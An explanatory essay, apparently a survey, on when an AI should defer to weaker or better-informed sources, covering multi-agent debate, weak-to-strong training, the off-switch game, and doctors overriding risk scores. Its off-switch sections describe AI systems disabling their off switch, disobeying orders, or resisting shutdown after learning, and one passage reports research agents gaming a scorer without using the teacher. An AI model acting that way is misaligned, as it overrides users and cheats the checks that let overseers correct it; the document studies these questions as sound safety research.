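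Reading these internal signals does not reliably improve decisions. When copies of each model debated freely, the researchers compared a vote based on what the agents said with one based on what their internal activity suggested. After the first round of debate, the vote based on what they said was at least as accurate for all four models.

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. But they ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons. An agent's "I strongly agree" may therefore reflect its instructions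 more than the argument it has just read. Because these questions have no correct answers, the result doesn't show whether the newer models were right to keep their positions.

### Protecting a correct minority

A remedy has to protect dissenters who are right without encouraging those who are wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions, and 686 of the debates ended with two agents against one. The lone agent was right in 175 of these (25.5%). Always siding with it would have cut overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

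The researchers trained a small statistical model to decide when to overturn the majority, using signs such as how much support each side's arguments received, whether the lone agent kept to its position, and whether it introduced new arguments. The system overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. GPT-4o, judging the whole debate, overturned 164, only 70 of them correctly. He and colleagues argue that the judge shares the debaters' blind spots, which fits the evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes.

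Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier in *Group Perspective Matters*. They train a controller to choose which of the other agents' answers each agent reads in the next round. They argue against the common practice of passing on only confident answers, because models are often confident when wrong, and the filter can then make conformity worse.

The table compares these remedies with others from the same group of studies.

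| Remedy | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promising agents a reward for correct answers | A changed prompt | No significant reduction in changes from right to wrong |
| Telling the agents most likely to change to think independently | A prediction of which agents will change | Fewer good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy |
| Asking a language model to judge the debate | An extra model call | Accuracy down 1.4 points |
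| Training a statistical model to overturn majorities | Past debates with known answers | Accuracy up 1.7 points, out of a possible 10.0 |
| Training a controller to choose what each agent reads | Training questions with known answers | Higher accuracy and less text than other debate methods |
| Naming the expert | Knowledge of who is best on each question | Accuracy up by 0 to 12 points |

The gain of 1.7 points may be overstated, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

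Remedies need some sign of which agents are right. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would change their answers, but not whether the change would be for the better. When they used the correct answers to select agents that were right but at high risk of giving in, telling those agents to think independently raised their accuracy by 14.6 points.

In the benchmark experiments, identifying the expert also required the correct answers, but an orchestrator can often use its task assignments instead. It knows which subagent has read the server log because it assigned the task, so it can tell who is better informed about the log's contents without knowing what caused the fault. The assignment doesn't show which agent is best at working out whether the wrong setting stopped the payments.

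## What can a strong model learn from a weaker teacher?

A small model may be better informed than an orchestrator because developers trained it on the true causes of the online shop's past faults. Suppose the small model labels each fault in a new batch with its probable cause, and the developers train the orchestrator on those labels. The orchestrator might copy the small model's mistakes, or it might learn from the imperfect labels what actually causes the shop's faults.

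AI researchers use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms its teacher. The teacher has learned from correct answers, which gives it information the student lacks, but the student has better judgement.

### The original experiment

The problem comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Working at OpenAI, they wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. For each task, they trained three models:

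1. The teacher, a small model, learned from correct answers and then labelled new examples.
2. The student, a large model, learned from the teacher's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model learned from correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best result the student could be expected to reach.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)/(ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

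If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover 0%.

All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The table shows the results on three kinds of task.

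| Task | What the models had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two answers to questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
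| Reward modelling | Predict which of several chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always outperform their teachers, but the weakest result is on predicting preferences, the task closest to practice because developers use such predictions to train chat assistants. In chess, a larger student recovered less of the performance gap when trained by the same teacher. Training in small steps, with each student teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess but made little or no difference on the other tasks.

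Ordinary training penalises a student whenever it disagrees with its teacher, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer. Suppose the teacher labels an example "yes" and the student predicts "no". Ordinary training pushes the student towards 100% "yes". If the student's answer gets three quarters of the weight and the teacher's label one quarter, training pushes the student towards only 25% "yes", so it can keep answering "no".

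With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the typical gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, as one would expect, because protecting a student's confident disagreements with its teacher helps only if the student is usually right in those cases.

The experiment is an imperfect match for the problem of the better-informed source. Burns and colleagues hoped the teacher's labels would draw out what the student had already learned, and did not expect them to add new knowledge. They acknowledge that the student's original training text probably included many of the tasks, at least indirectly. The labels therefore largely indicated which question the student should answer.

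### Errors that students copy and errors they leave behind

A student can beat its teacher because some of the teacher's errors are hard to learn. Suppose 25 past faults look alike to the student and all have the same cause, and the teacher labels each correctly 70% of the time, with errors that follow no pattern. The student cannot find a rule that reproduces the wrong labels, so it learns the most common label, which is right 98% of the time. But if the teacher blames a setting whenever the log contains a warning, the student may learn the same bad rule, because it can see the warnings too.

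Students in the OpenAI experiment copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. The researchers suggest that a large model has trouble fitting a small model's errors, at least when it has limited data. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as training continued, because the student had begun to fit the wrong labels.

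*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that something similar happens in a simplified model of image recognition. Some images contain an easy sign of the right answer, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard one, such as its tail, and some contain both. The teacher is too simple to use tails, so on images with only a tail it is right half the time, however long it trains. But it correctly labels images with both signs because it can use the face. The student can learn from these images what tails look like, and then recognise dogs from their tails alone.

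With plenty of data, the student made almost no errors on new images while its answers still differed from a substantial share of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training the student until it reproduced every label, its error rate rose nearly to the teacher's. A developer who has only the teacher's labels cannot easily tell when to stop training, because the student's agreement with those labels keeps rising while its accuracy falls.

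### When the less accurate teacher is the better one

If students copy only some errors, a teacher's accuracy is a poor measure of what a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for a simple kind of student that fits the best available formula to its teacher's numerical estimates. They measure error by the average squared difference from the truth, which they call risk. A teacher's risk has two parts, from errors the student can absorb and errors it cannot:

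teacher's risk = absorbable part + unabsorbable part,

student's risk = floor + absorbable part.

The floor is the risk the student would have even if it learned from correct answers. The student therefore outperforms the teacher exactly when the part of the teacher's error that the student can't absorb is larger than the floor.

Suppose the models estimate how long repairs will take, and the student's formula can use the size of a code change but not the time of day, which is unrelated to the size of the change. Real repair times depend partly on the time of day, so the student has a floor of 2. The table applies Li and Cai's numerical example to two pairs of teachers.

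| Teacher | Teacher's errors depend on | Teacher's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, Ann | Time of day | 8 | 2 |
| First pair, Bob | Size of the change | 2 | 4 |
| Second pair, Cat | Size of the change | 8 | 10 |
| Second pair, Dan | Time of day | 2 | 2 |

Both pairs of teachers have an average risk of 5, but their students' average risk is 3 for the first pair and 6 for the second. Ann is much less accurate than Bob but produces a better student, because the student cannot reproduce her errors. For the same reason, weighting sources by their reliability can be badly wrong for choosing what a student should learn from, even though it suits a decision-maker that uses their reports directly.

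A developer also cannot always identify the better teacher from the teachers' answers. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the examples, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are all identical, and only the correct answers differ. Training a student on a particular teacher's labels raises the risk from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Correct answers would help a developer tell the two situations apart, but more unlabelled examples would not.

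In simulations with up to 256 teachers, about 100 correct answers were enough to decide for every teacher whether training would help, with a 10% risk of any mistake, when the same missing fact settled all the decisions. When each decision depended on a different fact, 256 teachers required 749 correct answers. The proofs cover only squared error and students that learn in a linear way, and all the experiments used artificial data. We therefore don't yet know how often a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value when language models teach one another.

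### Choosing which labels to believe

Another way to avoid a teacher's errors is to remove them before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether each of a teacher's labels is right. Its input is the teacher's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces its answer, rather than the label's wording or the teacher's stated confidence. The student then learns only from the labels with the highest scores.

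In the main test, the trust function learned from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, and then scored the teacher's labels on five other such sets. The teacher had one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and was right 43.1% of the time. The table shows how well a student with 13 billion parameters did after training on different labels. The last column shows the OpenAI formula applied to the same results.

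| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share of the gain from true labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Unselected labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% | 18% | 84% |
| Labels the trust function selected | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the student's accuracy before training rather than the teacher's. This matters a lot here because the student was far better than its teacher from the start. By the OpenAI formula, it would have recovered 81% of the gap without learning anything. The newer measure better shows what a student gained from its teacher, and by that measure the unselected labels were nearly worthless.

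This student is an extreme case. Qwen3 students with a Qwen3 teacher got 71% to 87% of the possible gain from unselected labels and 93% to 104% from selected ones. But on mathematical problems, unselected labels lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while selected labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels.

A trust function estimates how reliable a source is on a particular question, which is more useful than a single figure for all questions. It has to be trained on questions with known correct answers, though these can differ from the questions it is later used on. On chess puzzles, a trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles ranked a correct label above a wrong one 84% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 did so 96% of the time. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers also used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep, but not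 which ones.

The method stops working when the type of task changes. A trust function trained on MMLU ranked correct labels above wrong ones 92% of the time on the other multiple-choice questions. One trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, when guessing would give 50%. Even on familiar tasks, training on selected labels doesn't always match training on true ones. On chess, the student with 13 billion parameters reached 41.5% with selected labels and 54.5% with true ones.

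The best chess result supports Li and Cai's point that label accuracy is not all that matters. A Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters scored 44.1% after learning from the teacher's labels on puzzles selected by the trust function, and 39.9% after learning from the same number of true labels on puzzles chosen without it. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the trust function's choice of puzzles.

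### Separating what a teacher learned from how well it reasons

A trained teacher's answers mix what it learned from correct answers with the limits of a small model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, separate the two by comparing the teacher with an earlier copy of itself. They take a small model from before and after training on problems with checkable answers, and measure how much the training raised or lowered the probability of each possible next word. They then apply these changes to the strong model:

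student's new probability ∝ student's old probability × (teacher's probability after training/teacher's probability before training).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and is used because the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The full method also has a setting for how strongly to apply the change.

Suppose a model solving a problem can check its calculation, carry on or stop. The table shows invented probabilities for each.

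| Next step | Teacher before training | Teacher after training | Student at first | Student after applying the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Carry on | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Stop | 30% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

Training made the small teacher model check its work more often, but it still does so less often than the student did at the outset. Copying the trained teacher would therefore make the student check less, while adopting the change that training made in the teacher will make it check more.

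The researchers found this difference on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training had raised the small teacher model's score from 28.5% to 51.3%. A student with seven billion parameters started at 56.7%. Its score fell to about 50% when it copied the teacher, but rose to 63.1% when the researchers applied the change that training had made in the teacher. A stronger student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%, although its teacher scored far below 72.5%.

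Copying a weaker teacher can also have mixed effects during a model's initial training on general text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), teachers and students learned from equal amounts of text. A student with eight billion parameters was worse at predicting text like its training data with each of the smaller teachers than with no teacher. Weaker teachers still generally helped students predict other kinds of text and do other tasks.

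### Attempts with a larger model

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to learn from weak teachers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% after another five days.

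Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The agents could submit any number of attempts, and a server scored each one against the correct answers. A developer without those answers could not have run this search. Some agents also found ways to score well without the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they show that a high score does not prove that a student learned from its teacher.

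One of the successful methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, applies the server-log calculation to every training example. It starts with the strong model's probability for each answer. It then estimates how often the teacher would give its label if each answer were true, given the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It combines the two using Bayes' rule and trains the student on the resulting probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The method then repeats the calculation with the trained student's probabilities in place of the original model's.

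Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's regular training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The model's initial preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it to choose A or B, without reasoning first. One trial of one method does not show that large models cannot learn from weak teachers, but the method has not yet matched its near-complete success with small models.

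### Thousands of labels and a single report

In the example of 25 similar faults, a teacher that was right 70% of the time could produce a student that was right 98% of the time, because the teacher's unrelated errors cancelled out during training. An orchestrator that receives a single report from that teacher while working, and has to decide about the fault immediately, cannot average the report with others on similar faults, so the report is still only 70% likely to be right.

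In all these experiments, the teacher and student also see the same question, whereas a subagent may have read a log that the orchestrator has not. An orchestrator trained to keep its own answer when it confidently disagrees with a weaker model, as in the OpenAI experiment, might do the same when the subagent's answer is based on that log. Training that helps a student ignore a weak teacher's errors could then lead the orchestrator to ignore a fact it needs.

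Burns and colleagues came closest to testing a decision at run time when they put five examples with the teacher's labels into the strong model's prompt instead of training it on them. Strong models did worse with these labels than with five correct ones, but the largest did about as well as with ordinary training on the teacher's labels, or better. The examples showed the model what kind of answer to give, though none was about the question it had to answer.

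Some of the methods might still be useful at run time. A trust function could score a subagent's report if the developers have access to the subagent's activations, though an orchestrator normally receives only text. Feng and colleagues compare a teacher before and after training. An orchestrator could make a similar comparison by asking the subagent for the probable cause of the fault before and after the subagent reads the log.

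Suppose that reading the log raises the subagent's confidence that the setting is at fault from 60% to 90%. This multiplies its odds by 6, from 1.5:1 to 9:1. If the subagent interprets the log well, and the log is independent of the orchestrator's other evidence, an orchestrator that was 80% confident that the code was at fault should now be 40% confident. If it instead multiplied its own odds by the subagent's final odds of 9:1, its confidence would drop to 31%, because it would be counting the subagent's initial guess as evidence from the log. None of these studies tested whether language models report their confidence accurately enough for this to work.

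## When should an AI defer to people who know their own aims and circumstances?

A person who uses an AI system has information about her aims and her circumstances that the system cannot get by reasoning, such as that she has just sold her car. She can be wrong about either, but the AI usually has much less evidence about her aims than about her circumstances, so the arguments for deferring to her differ between the two.

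### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the first kind of information as a game between a person and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. She knows, although she could not write down all her preferences in advance. The robot has three options:

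- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch and going ahead.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 points to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot waits, she allows the action only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

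Waiting helps the robot only because the person's choice depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning switched the robot off 20% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 3.2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good.

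Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls to 4, the value of acting at once, when e is one third. The table shows how the comparison changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
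|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If a good action gained as much as a bad one lost, waiting would be better exactly when her reliability exceeded the robot's confidence, as in the server-log example. Here, waiting is better even at somewhat lower reliability, because a bad action does twice as much harm as a good one does good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

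Whether the AI should wait for the person's decision also depends on which kind of mistake she tends to make. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. In the first example, waiting is then better than not asking if twice the rate at which she blocks good actions, plus the rate at which she allows bad ones, is below 100%. Someone who approves everything never blocks a good action but allows every bad one, so asking her is worth exactly as much as not asking.

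Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she would block 12% of the good actions in this example but allow only 2% of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth 7 points.

### Asking and then ignoring the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little error in a person's answers can remove an AI's reason to defer to them. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks all values from −10 to 90 are equally likely for her, so he is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants, because Rob then avoids the bookings she would dislike.

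Rob may mishear her, though, or she may not be honest, even with herself. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, he does better to book without asking. At 2%, Rob should be 84% sure after a "no" that she does not want the hotel, yet booking it is still worth 2.8 points on average, because respecting a misleading "no" loses 45 points on average and respecting an accurate one saves only 5.

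Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer if he could then do as he liked, but deferring means he can't book if she refuses. An AI can therefore have a good reason to listen to people without having any reason to obey them.

The example assumes that Alice is as likely to give a misleading answer about a hotel she would love as about one she would hardly notice. If her mistakes were mostly about hotels that made little difference to her, Rob would have more reason to defer to a "no". His decision also depends on how strongly she feels, which is hard to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that learns how much butter a person likes in a risotto from their choices between pairs of recipes. The robot can learn which recipes the person prefers, but it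 can't learn by how much from the choices alone.

Booking may be right given what Rob believes, but Neth argues that those beliefs may be badly wrong. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make an AI safe even if its designers could not specify human preferences correctly. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are probably just as hard to specify correctly.

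### A robot that thinks it has learned enough

The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait, and that uncertainty shrinks as the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of an action's value to a person should wait only if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues model human error differently, assuming that people choose almost at random between options they like about equally. They reach the similar conclusion that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

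Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person, some of them mistaken, and uses them to estimate what she wants. They proved that acting on the best estimate serves her at least as well on average as always obeying, and equally well only if she never errs. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

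That is good for her if the robot's model of her is right. But suppose a cooking robot assumes that people want either as much butter as possible or as little as possible. When she asks for a medium amount, no preference in its model explains the order, so it treats the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things people cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to do better than a robot that always obeyed.

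Some AI safety researchers take the objection further, arguing that a capable AI could learn about people by watching them, without letting them switch it off. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer. If it foresaw this, it might already resist being switched off, so that it could use what it would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her choice, but a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

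Defenders of the approach reply that an AI does no harm by ignoring a mistaken order if it has correctly learned what people want. The danger, they say, is an AI that is confident but wrong, which can happen if it never considered people's true preferences as a possibility. They are right about the problem but don't solve it, because people want an off switch partly to protect against that mistake.

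As a more practical protection, Milli and colleagues suggest that designers give the robot too rich a model of human preferences rather than too simple a one, and have it obey every order at first. Meanwhile, the robot checks whether its model can explain each order, considered separately. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not harm the others. The check detects only gaps that show up in the orders, so a robot could pass it and still misunderstand a situation that has not yet arisen.

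Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes giving an AI several separate goals. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi ranks these goals in strict order, and the proof that the AI accepts correction does not require the AI to be unsure what people want. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. The AI then accepts being switched off even when it is sure that the person is mistaken, so this is closer to obedience than to deference.

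An AI can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will be ineffective if it is less confident than its evidence warrants. In the table, a robot that is 99% confident gains only 0.2 points by asking, so it should not ask if interrupting the person does more harm than that.

An AI also has less reason to defer when it has information the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the AI's best choice can then be to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

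### The broken leg

An AI that knew exactly what someone wanted could still do something disastrous because it lacked a fact that person knew. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts, gave an example of such a fact. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is, because broken legs are too rare to have been in the data behind it.

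Doctors often claim to have information of this kind. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested the claim with the records of 3,617 patients who came to American emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

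About 42% of the patients turned out to need the hospital, because they needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back. The table compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
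| Patients the doctor chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Decisions based on the score were correct more often than the doctors' decisions at each of these cut-offs. That alone does not show that the doctors judged badly, because sending home a patient who is bleeding dangerously is far worse than admitting one who is not. The rule that gave the most correct decisions would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed the hospital.

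To find out whether the doctors had information that was missing from the score, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and asked what would have happened if the doctors' decisions about the two had been swapped. In most pairs, a swap would have made no difference, because both patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. In the remaining pairs, swaps would help about as often as they hurt if the doctors had no extra information. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have added a mistake in 42 and removed one in only 2.

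The doctors must therefore have used something beyond the nine facts, which no formula using only those facts could reproduce. But admission may itself make an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this effect is small because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because they also counted patients who went home and came back.

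The doctors' extra information did not make their decisions very useful on average. In a later study of the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided them into seven groups within which simple formulas could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Adding the doctors' decisions to the prediction for each group lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance. The decisions still helped to separate patients by risk within the groups, so a hospital might gain by using them selectively. Under one rule the researchers considered, decisions would be automated only for patients with a predicted risk of at least 90%, and doctors would make the rest.

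### How an informed override can lower accuracy

An expert who overrides a formula can have real information and still make the results worse overall. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an expert overrides it in 80. In 30 of those, she correctly overrides it because she knows a decisive fact it leaves out, such as that someone has a broken leg. In the other 50, the formula is right, and she overrides it because of something that seems important but isn't. She corrects 30 errors and introduces 50, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

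Her overrides are still informative, because the formula is wrong in 38% of the cases she overrides and only 18% of those she leaves alone. But replacing the formula's answer whenever she objects helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of those cases. A decision-maker that treated her objection as a reason to check the case, and could tell the 30 good objections from the 50 bad ones, would be right 83% of the time.

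An expert can also know more than a formula but predict worse because she misjudges the facts they share. Alur and colleagues describe such an expert in their 2023 paper, and this example is a simplified version. Suppose recorded facts make a repair 1 or 5 hours longer or shorter than usual, each equally often, and a fact that only the engineer knows adds or subtracts 1 hour. A formula that uses the recorded facts perfectly is always off by 1 hour. The engineer knows the direction of both effects but treats each as 1 hour, so she is right half the time and off by 4 hours the other half, for an average error of 2 hours. Someone who adjusted the formula's prediction by 1 hour in the direction the engineer gave for her private fact would make no errors.

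Other overrides do harm because the expert has different aims, as with the social worker who investigates too rarely. Xu also mentions doctors who give too much weight to striking signs that aren't very predictive. Asking the expert for evidence helps with both problems, as it does with a subagent. The decision-maker can combine a fact like "she takes blood thinners" with the score, but "she looks unwell to me" gives only the expert's verdict.

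*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. It concludes that people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That makes sense if the person and the AI have the same information. But if the person can see a broken leg that the AI cannot, an unconditional commitment stops them from using that fact. A hospital could instead agree in advance which facts justify an override, such as a medicine that the AI's score leaves out, and follow the score otherwise.

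### When a user corrects an assistant

Suppose an AI assistant plans a journey on the assumption that the user will drive, because 80% of people in her area do. She replies that she has no car. Later the assistant tells her that 17 × 24 is 408, and she replies that it is 418. For comparison, assume that she is right 95% of the time both about her own circumstances and about arithmetic.

Under the rule from the server-log example, the assistant's confidence that she will drive should fall from 80% to 17%. If it was 99.9% confident of the sum, it should still be 98% confident after she objects. She is equally reliable in both cases, but the assistant had only a statistic for predicting whether she would drive, while it had everything it needed to do the sum and can recheck it.

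Many corrections combine facts the user knows best with reasoning the assistant can check. A user might write that she takes two 20 mg tablets three times a day, for a total of 100 mg. The assistant should accept the number of tablets she gives but do the multiplication itself, which gives 120 mg. People can also be wrong about their own lives, so if the strength of the tablets matters, the assistant can ask her to read it from the packet, just as it would ask a subagent for the decisive line of a log.

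An AI should distinguish what a user wants from how she plans to achieve it. Suppose a user wants to pay as little interest as possible and has decided to put $1,000 towards a loan at 3% before a credit card at 20%. Over a year, this would save her about $30, while paying the card would save about $200. Her knowledge of what she wants gives the AI no reason to doubt that calculation. If she then explains that the loan is from her brother and she hates owing him money, she has revealed another aim. The interest calculation is the same, but the loan may now be the right debt to pay first.

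Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. A sycophantic assistant would accept a user's word that they have no car, but also that 17 × 24 is 418. The small models that followed hints even from a source the prompt described as never right show a similar weakness. But other models trusted documents more than users, so we cannot assume that models always give users too much weight.

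How often an assistant gives in is a poor measure of sycophancy. Suppose users raise 100 objections, 50 about arithmetic, of which 5 are right, and 50 about their own lives, of which 48 are right. An assistant that always gives in ends up with the right answer 53 times, and one that never gives in, 47 times. An assistant that gives in only to the objections about users' own lives does so 50 times and ends up with the right answer 93 times. One that decides by coin toss would also give in about 50 times, but would end up with the right answer only about 50 times.

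## What should an orchestrator, a reviewer or an assistant do when a weaker source contradicts it?

A decision-maker should first work out which part of the disagreement the source is better placed to judge, then get the evidence for that part before deciding what to do. The first two steps take little effort and often resolve the disagreement.

1. Ask whether the claim depends on access or on reasoning. In the online shop, what the setting is depends on access, but whether it stops payments also depends on reasoning.
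2. Ask for the observation behind the conclusion, such as a log entry, an incident report or a notice from the council.
3. Check the observation directly if that is cheap.
4. Ask what else the source saw. A broad question can bring out a fact that neither party knew was important.
5. If the evidence is still incomplete, compare the source's record on this kind of claim with one's own confidence. Under the simple assumptions of the server-log calculation, the decision-maker should switch when the source's reliability is higher.
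6. Act on the report, hold to the original plan, or escalate, which means asking somebody with more knowledge or authority. The choice depends on what each mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the support for its steps varies.

| Step | Kind of support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access from reasoning | Reasoning only | Follows from the difference between information and judgement |
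| Ask for the observation | Experiments on small, artificial tasks | In Chu and Shen's test, the underlying facts gave more right answers than the agents' probabilities |
| Check it | Experiments with mixed results | Liu and Gao's separate check clearly helped one model but not another |
| Ask what else the source saw | Experiments on a related task | In HiddenBench, agents of equal standing did much better when they exchanged facts before voting |
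| Compare record with confidence | Mathematics | Follows from Bayes' rule if the reliabilities are known, though some models largely ignore a source's stated reliability |
| Weigh the costs | Reasoning only | Follows from comparing expected losses |

The last step can use a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the report is right, A the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and H the cost of holding if it is right. Acting is better than holding when

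p > A/(A + H).

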